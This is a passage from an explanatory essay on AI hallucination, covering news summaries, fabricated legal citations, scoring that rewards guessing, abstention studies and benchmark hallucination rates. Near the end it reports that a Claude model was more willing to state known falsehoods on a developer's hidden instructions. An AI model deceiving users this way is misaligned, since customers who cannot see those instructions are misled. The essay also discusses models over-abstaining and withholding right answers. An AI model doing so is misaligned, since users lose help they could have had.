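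ChatGPT's false claim gave the company strong evidence of demand for a useful feature that it hadn't planned to build that year. But the claim was false until the company built the feature, and it led people to sign up for a site that couldn't do what they wanted. The company could have learned of the demand without a falsehood if ChatGPT had told users that Soundslice couldn't play tablature but that this would be a sensible feature to request. It would probably have heard from fewer people, though, because most users don't write to a company about a feature it lacks.

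Some developers now collect such guesses on purpose. Steve Yegge watched which typed commands coding agents tried in his program Beads, then added them. He reports, in a passage quoted by Willison, that "nearly every guess by an agent is now correct". In an online discussion of Holovaty's post, the programmer kragen described asking GPT-4 to guess how a piece of software works instead of explaining it to the model. Sometimes the guess is better than the existing design, and kragen changes the software to match.

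When a model guesses wrong about a software interface, its guess is often a good prediction of what people would expect to find there. The software's maintainers can treat a wrong function name as a design suggestion, but for most users, who can't change the interface, it is an error. A completion tool would serve both groups if it could distinguish the user's own code from other people's. It could then propose new functions in the user's project, offer to write them, and use only existing functions everywhere else.

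### What a news summary adds to its sources

Every sentence in a news summary is a claim about the world, but even a careful summary contains statements that none of its sources made.

Suppose a local paper reports in the morning that four people are missing after a ferry capsized. At noon a news agency reports that rescuers have found two passengers alive, and in the afternoon the coastguard announces that the search is continuing. A good summary would be "Two people are still missing after a ferry capsized." No report contains that sentence. The summariser has to infer that the reports concern the same ferry, that the two people found were among the four reported missing, and that no one else has been found since noon. If the paper's first count left out a missing passenger, the summary would be wrong.

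The summariser also has to choose what to leave out. If the ferry had failed a safety inspection the week before, a summary that omitted this could mislead readers even if every word were true. A tool that added nothing to its sources could only print extracts, and it would still have to choose which ones.

Checking a summary against its sources is also different from checking it against the facts. In December 2024 Willison searched Google for a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, and the AI summary above the results gave a plot and release date for one. The details came from a website where fans describe films they would like to see. Some readers objected when Willison called this a hallucination, since the model had summarised the page it was given. Willison replied that Google's system as a whole had still made a false statement, and he is right under the falsehood definition. The summary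 also wasn't entirely faithful to its source, because the website introduces its films as fans' ideas and the summary presented one as news.

Quotation marks can similarly change the force of a sentence. In May 2026 the *New York Times* corrected an article that had misquoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it. Even a fair summary of someone's opinions becomes false inside quotation marks, because readers take the marks to mean that the person used those words.

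In December 2024, an Apple feature that summarizes phone notifications condensed BBC alerts into a false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. A few weeks later, it produced a summary under the BBC's name stating that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when he had only won his semi-final. Littler went on to win the final, so the summary would have been a good prediction, but it was false as a news report. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

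### How often do assistants get the news wrong?

The largest study of the question is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions about the news in May and June 2025. According to DW (2025), journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

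They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. That figure covers several kinds of fault, though people often quote it as an error rate. In 31 percent of answers, the sources were missing or wrong, or did not support the claims. Significant inaccuracies, including hallucinations and outdated information, affected 20 percent, and 14 percent lacked important context. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly with sources, while the other three ranged from 30 to 37 percent. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34 percent.

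The journalists rated accuracy and support from sources separately, so the study measured both truth and faithfulness. An answer could be correct but link to a page that didn't contain the claim. That is still a serious fault for a news reader, because the link is the only quick way to check the claim.

Assistants did worst when they had to work out the most from their sources. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47 percent for the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake and 48 percent for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The number of host countries was settled and widely published. The death toll kept changing, so an assistant had to work out which report was the latest, and the trade war question required judgement.

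The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. On its own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds. The assistants improved without refusing more often. They refused 3 percent of questions in the BBC's first round and 17 of 3,113 across all the broadcasters in the second. A weakness of the study is that its questions asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reports where possible. Few users would do that, and it may have made the sourcing harder.

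The EBU was still relying on these figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although the assistants had changed a good deal by then. The article also cites a survey in which 10 percent of people used chatbots for news, up from 7 percent a year earlier.

A smaller test from August 2026 is more encouraging. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They tested six chatbots and four search engines with these questions, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. According to Huo (2026), in *AI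 chatbots may be better than search engines*, the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

A chatbot that was only faithful to its prompt and sources would have failed this test, because it would have repeated the propaganda in the question's premise or on the first page it found. But the questions covered only planted falsehoods, so the result doesn't show how often the same chatbots now misreport ordinary stories.

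Companies may soon have a stronger reason to care about accuracy. In June 2026 Willison drew attention to a German ruling that made Google liable for errors in its AI summaries. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders defended the ruling, arguing that a company would be liable if it had paid people to write the same thing.

### Invented cases in court

The harm from fabrication is clearest in legal research, because judges put it on record. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two Manhattan lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and fined the lawyers.

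Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has kept a public count of such cases since 2025. It had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Nadia Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so the count misses anything that nobody noticed.

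The number of new cases is now falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the quarter. He mainly credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. American courts alone handle tens of millions of cases a year, which supports his view. Science may have a bigger problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in research papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain at least 146,932 references to works that don't exist.

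Each legal case can still do damage. In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister at the High Court in London relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) lists it among at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Linda Kevins, a judge in New York, has warned that invented rulings waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and may harm the reputation of the judges they name (AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). Lawyers who cite invented rulings don't always lose, because some of them are right about the law anyway.

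Legal research tools that search real documents still hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer tools are probably better, but a lawyer who finds a real case can still misdescribe it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants pointed out that a brief contained invented quotations from real decisions. The lawyer, who had used an AI tool to revise the brief, filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of what the cases had decided. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

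Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, provides a free online tool that can find an invented case in seconds. But only a careful reader will notice that a real case doesn't support the argument it's cited for. Legal filings may therefore have improved less than the falling number of fake cases suggests.

Even in legal work, a purely factual tool would be poor at making arguments. The American rule on court filings that Castel applied requires a lawyer's arguments to rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for extending, changing or reversing it. A lawyer may therefore argue that a decision about telegrams should cover email, even though no court has ever held that, as long as the telegram decision is real.

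### What "factual" should mean for each tool

A code completion tool should be factual about whatever the code refers to outside itself. The packages, functions and file headings have to exist, behave as the code assumes and be the ones the programmer meant. The rest of the program has to work, which tests can check. Programmers would lose a great deal if the tool stopped devising that part, so the claim that losing creativity does no harm is false for code.

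The claim that these tools should be purely factual is closer to true for news than for code completion. Readers lose nothing if a digest never invents events, numbers or quotations, but it still has to draw inferences to combine the ferry reports. It should therefore prefer reliable sources, draw only conclusions that they support, and present a rumour as a rumour and a fan's idea for a film as an idea. It should also say where reports conflict or may be out of date. For example, "Two people are thought to be missing, based on a count from this morning" would still be accurate if another passenger were found later.

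A legal brief must cite real cases that are still in force and describe them accurately, but the argument built on them can be as original as the lawyer likes.

Some documents should contain nothing of a model's own. In an English serious assault case listed in Bot Mutiny, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for "the most tear-jerking" victim statement, one that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Even if Copilot had kept to the facts in the transcript, the statement would have been unacceptable, because the court needed to hear from the witness in her own words.

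## Can one model be factual and inventive on request?

A lawyer may want real cases and an original argument from the same tool, often in the same paragraph. Altman aims for a model that is creative or factual as the user requires, which would meet that need. Such a model has to detect when it lacks the information to answer, then guess or decline depending on the request. Post-training could teach this, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give higher scores for guessing, whatever the request.

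### Why guessing wins on tests

A typical test of a language model gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess at an unknown birthday therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, however small its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a multiple-choice exam in which a student can only lose by leaving a question blank.

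Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and which version of a model to release. A technique that makes a model admit ignorance can lower the model's score and make developers less likely to adopt it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives even slight credit for "I don't know". WildBench uses an AI judge to score replies to real users out of ten. The judge is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some hallucinations, so a partly invented answer can score higher than an honest "I don't know".

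An accuracy score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined questions. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, and almost never declined to answer. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined the rest. Ranking them by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

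### A price for wrong answers

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some exams for students have long done. If a wrong answer costs L points and an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L. Abstaining scores zero. To make answering worthwhile only when p is above some threshold t, the penalty has to be

L = t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer given with 60 percent confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Without the penalty, the expected score would be 0.6.

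| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does little harm, while a wrong figure for a lift's capacity could kill someone. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* therefore proposes "open rubrics", which state the penalty in the question itself. For example, a prompt might include the rule that a wrong answer loses three points and "I don't know" loses none. The same test can then call for caution on one question and a best guess on the next, and show whether the model adjusts.

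### Pricing facts and ideas differently

The same arithmetic can cover requests for ideas. Suppose a gardener's tomato plants are wilting, and a model assigns a 40 percent probability to a fungus, 30 percent to overwatering and 15 percent to damaged roots. The gardener asks for the cause, and a wrong answer loses three points. The model's best answer has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so it should reply that it can't tell.

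If the gardener instead asks what to check, a wrong suggestion wastes only the time it takes to rule out. If finding the cause earns one point and each check subtracts a tenth of a point, any cause with more than a 10 percent chance is worth listing, so the model should offer all three. Its knowledge and probabilities haven't changed, and neither reply contains a hallucination as long as the model presents the causes as possibilities.

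Few users say how serious an error would be, as the *Nature* paper concedes. "What's wrong with my tomatoes?" could be a request for a diagnosis or for suggestions, and the model has to infer which from the wording and context. Some requests, such as the novelist's scene set in Paris in 1789, mix invention with facts that have to be right, and a single error penalty for the whole reply can't treat the two differently.

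The proposed scoring also sorts replies only into correct, incorrect and abstaining, so it has no category for a guess that the model labels as a guess. The researchers recognise that tests should eventually handle phrases such as "I would guess". But they would still call a wrong answer a hallucination even if the model stated zero confidence in it, partly because some users ignore such warnings. The falsehood definition would not count that answer as a hallucination. A test that penalised labelled guesses in the same way as false assertions would discourage conjecture as well as fabrication.

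### Do models respond to stated stakes?

GPT-5-mini usually declines to answer SimpleQA questions, but it will guess when told to. The researchers ran the test again with an instruction that wrong answers carried no penalty and that the model should make its best guess. The share of questions it declined fell from 63.2 percent to 1.5 percent. It got 21.8 percent right, slightly more than o4-mini under the same instruction, and 76.7 percent wrong. Only about 9 percent of the extra answers were right, which suggests that the model had mostly been right to decline.

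In the main experiment, from February 2026, the researchers added a simple check to four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers when the prompt did not mention scoring. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by a percentage point.

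| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt explained the scoring, the check helped all four models at every penalty the researchers tried. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty, there was no reason to abstain, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead, and accuracy rose by one or two percentage points.

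A model's default caution can keep it from giving correct answers it could produce. Without the check, Opus 4.5 got 37 percent of the questions right when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 46 percent when the prompt told it to guess.

The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they were overconfident and still answered far too often. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

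This qualifies OpenAI's reply to people who think hallucination is inevitable. In the company's announcement of their work, Kalai and colleagues write that it isn't, because models "can abstain when uncertain". They add that this can sometimes be easier for a small model than a large one, since a model that knows no Māori can decline every question in the language, while one that knows a little has to judge each answer. They are right that a model doesn't have to assert a guess, but one that abstains at the wrong times will either keep hallucinating or withhold much of what it knows.

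### What happens inside the model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. One group of features, active by default, made the model decline to answer. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activated "known entity" features, which suppressed that group and let the model answer. An invented name, Michael Batkin, did not activate them, so the model declined. When the researchers activated the known-entity features artificially, the model answered that Batkin played chess. They suggested that ordinary hallucinations can start in a similar way, when a name is familiar to a model but the model has little other information about the person.

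In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make this decision. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones included questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and questions that needed a missing document.

From the scores a model gives to possible first tokens, the researchers took the highest among those that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest among those that would begin an abstention. For one unanswerable question, the difference was 3.25. Since the scores are logarithms, the best answering token was about 26 times as likely as the best abstaining one. The sign of the difference matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6 percent of cases.

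The difference tended to be smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models' internal activity carried information about whether they could answer. Yet the models leaned towards answering more than a quarter of these questions. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues made the influence of every component in each model adjustable and searched for the ones that affected the decision. Typically only about 5 percent did. The components that pushed towards answering were concentrated in earlier layers, and those that pushed towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

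Simply turning up the abstaining components made the models more cautious, reducing answers to unanswerable questions from about 30 to 20 percent but raising needless abstentions from 32 to about 42 percent. The researchers got better results by training a small separate network to read the relevant components individually and decide whether the model should answer. Correct decisions rose from about 69 to 81 percent, and needless abstentions fell from 32 to 13 percent. So the models already contained much of the information they needed to abstain well, but they didn't use all of it when deciding whether to answer.

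Both studies provide some evidence that a model's decision to answer is partly separate from the content of its answer, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a cautious model to remain inventive. But neither study tested whether changing that decision affects how the model generates ideas. The separation also isn't clean. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that push towards answering, the models became worse at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so those components do more than promote answering. Schapiro and colleagues also found that boosting creativity lowered scores on a knowledge test, which is another reason for caution.

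A direct test would be to turn up the abstaining components, then ask the model factual questions and ask it for unusual uses for a brick. If it declined more of the factual questions but still listed as many good uses, the switch could be turned up without making the model less inventive. The circuit study also covers only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information. A wrong birthday is a different kind of error, because the question has an answer that the model hasn't learned.

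### How many right answers does abstention cost?

A model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure will sometimes withhold a right answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured this by asking models for a best guess after every abstention. Their method needs no training. In the prompt, they offer the model one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know", ask how confident it is, and add five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

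The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts. All figures are percentages. The last two columns show the share of would-be errors the model withheld and the share of would-be right answers it still gave.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, among answers given | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 97 | 53 | 5 | 99 |
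| Instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29 | 22 | 88 | 47 |
| Cut-off based on the model's stated confidence | 56 | 32 | 66 | 82 |
| *I-CALM* | 56 | 36 | 64 | 81 |

The plain instruction to admit uncertainty prevented the most errors but also suppressed more than half of the right answers. Its effect depended heavily on the model. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70 percent of the questions, while a small Llama model answered 0.2 percent, too few to be useful. Stating the payoffs avoided such extreme abstention. Zong and colleagues found that their method targeted errors better than a confidence cut-off on average across three models, although the cut-off did slightly better with GPT-5 mini.

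Under these payoffs, a model should answer only when it is more than 70 percent confident, because 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If GPT-5 mini had followed that rule with accurate confidence, at least 70 percent of its answers would have been right. About 64 percent were, which is another sign of overconfidence.

Training can reduce the trade-off. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, with confidence thresholds of 65 and 85 percent. When they only told the model the threshold, it gave about 45 right and 34 wrong answers per 100 TriviaQA questions. They then had the model answer every question and used its own estimate of whether each answer was right, corrected for overconfidence, to decide which ones to show. This left about 16 right and 5 wrong answers per 100 questions.

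Finally, they trained a copy of the model to judge the answers. Its better judgement let through about 26 right answers per 100 questions, about ten more than before, with roughly the same number of wrong ones. But the system still showed nothing for 69 of every 100 questions, many of which the model could have answered correctly.

The trained judge had learned when to trust answers to one set of questions, but this ability carried over only partly to others. On NQ-Open, which consists of questions that people typed into Google, 43 percent of the answers it approved were marked wrong, and its average score was below zero. Some of those answers were right but worded differently from the official ones. Even after the researchers corrected the marks on the answers they had reviewed, the judge had no demonstrated advantage over abstaining every time.

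Terven and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model practises choosing between an answer and "I don't know". The results varied too much between runs to show that any of their changes to the training helped. One difficulty is that this training compares several attempts at the same question. The scoring subtracts the same amount from right and wrong answers, so a right answer scores one point more than a wrong one whatever the threshold. The model can therefore learn when to abstain only if some of its attempts are "I don't know".

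### How often do current models hallucinate?

Published hallucination rates can differ greatly for the same behaviour because researchers divide the number of errors by different totals. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 10 wrong. A second answers 10 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 80. Both give wrong answers to 10 percent of the questions. But of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, wrong answers make up 100 percent for the first model and 11 percent for the second.

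*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 benchmark from Artificial Analysis that covers fields such as law, health and software, uses the latter definition. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how a model responds when it lacks the correct answer, rather than how often a user sees an error. The benchmark also reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

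Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 69 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, so it must have answered about 59 percent correctly and 5 percent wrongly. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon was much better at declining when it couldn't answer correctly.

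Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, but it wasn't among the top three for net score. It must therefore have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate may be low partly because it readily declines to answer, so the rate alone doesn't show that it is the most useful model.

Progress has been fast. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, which means they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The rise to 54 probably understates the improvement, because the current version has dropped questions that had become too easy.

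OpenAI reported that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2 to 4.2 percent with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web (2026). Comparing the new rate with Gemini 4 Argon's 4 percent is valid only if both rates use similar questions and the same denominator.

Newer models do not always abstain more. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The result probably also applies to Fable 5.1, since the Fable and Mythos models differ mainly in their safeguards. The benchmark figures above predate the successors to both models, which Anthropic introduced on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

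The same report describes a risk of making truthfulness adjustable. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow a developer's instructions to say something it knew was false, if it judged the harm to be low. Users often can't see those instructions, so unlike a novelist who asks for invention, a customer who asks a shop's chatbot about a product may not know whether the developer has told it to make things up.

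### Testing facts and ideas together

None of these abstention studies measured creativity. They show that a model can guess or decline on request, and that training can improve its choices, but all their questions had either a factual answer or no answer. They don't show whether a model that has learned to decline more often also becomes more cautious when someone asks for ideas.

An experiment could train several copies of one model with different penalties for wrong answers, from zero to nine points. Each copy would answer factual questions and propose explanations for puzzling laboratory results, with a prompt stating that untested ideas were welcome. Experts would judge how original and plausible the ideas were without knowing which copy wrote them. The researchers would also count how many distinct ideas each copy offered and how often it declined to offer any.

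If the heavily penalised copies declined more factual questions but still produced as many ideas of the same quality, one model could be both careful and inventive. If they produced fewer good ideas even when the prompt invited speculation, abstention training would have made them less inventive. The researchers could then train the model on both kinds of request, penalising false answers to factual questions and rewarding promising conjectures, to see whether this prevents the loss.
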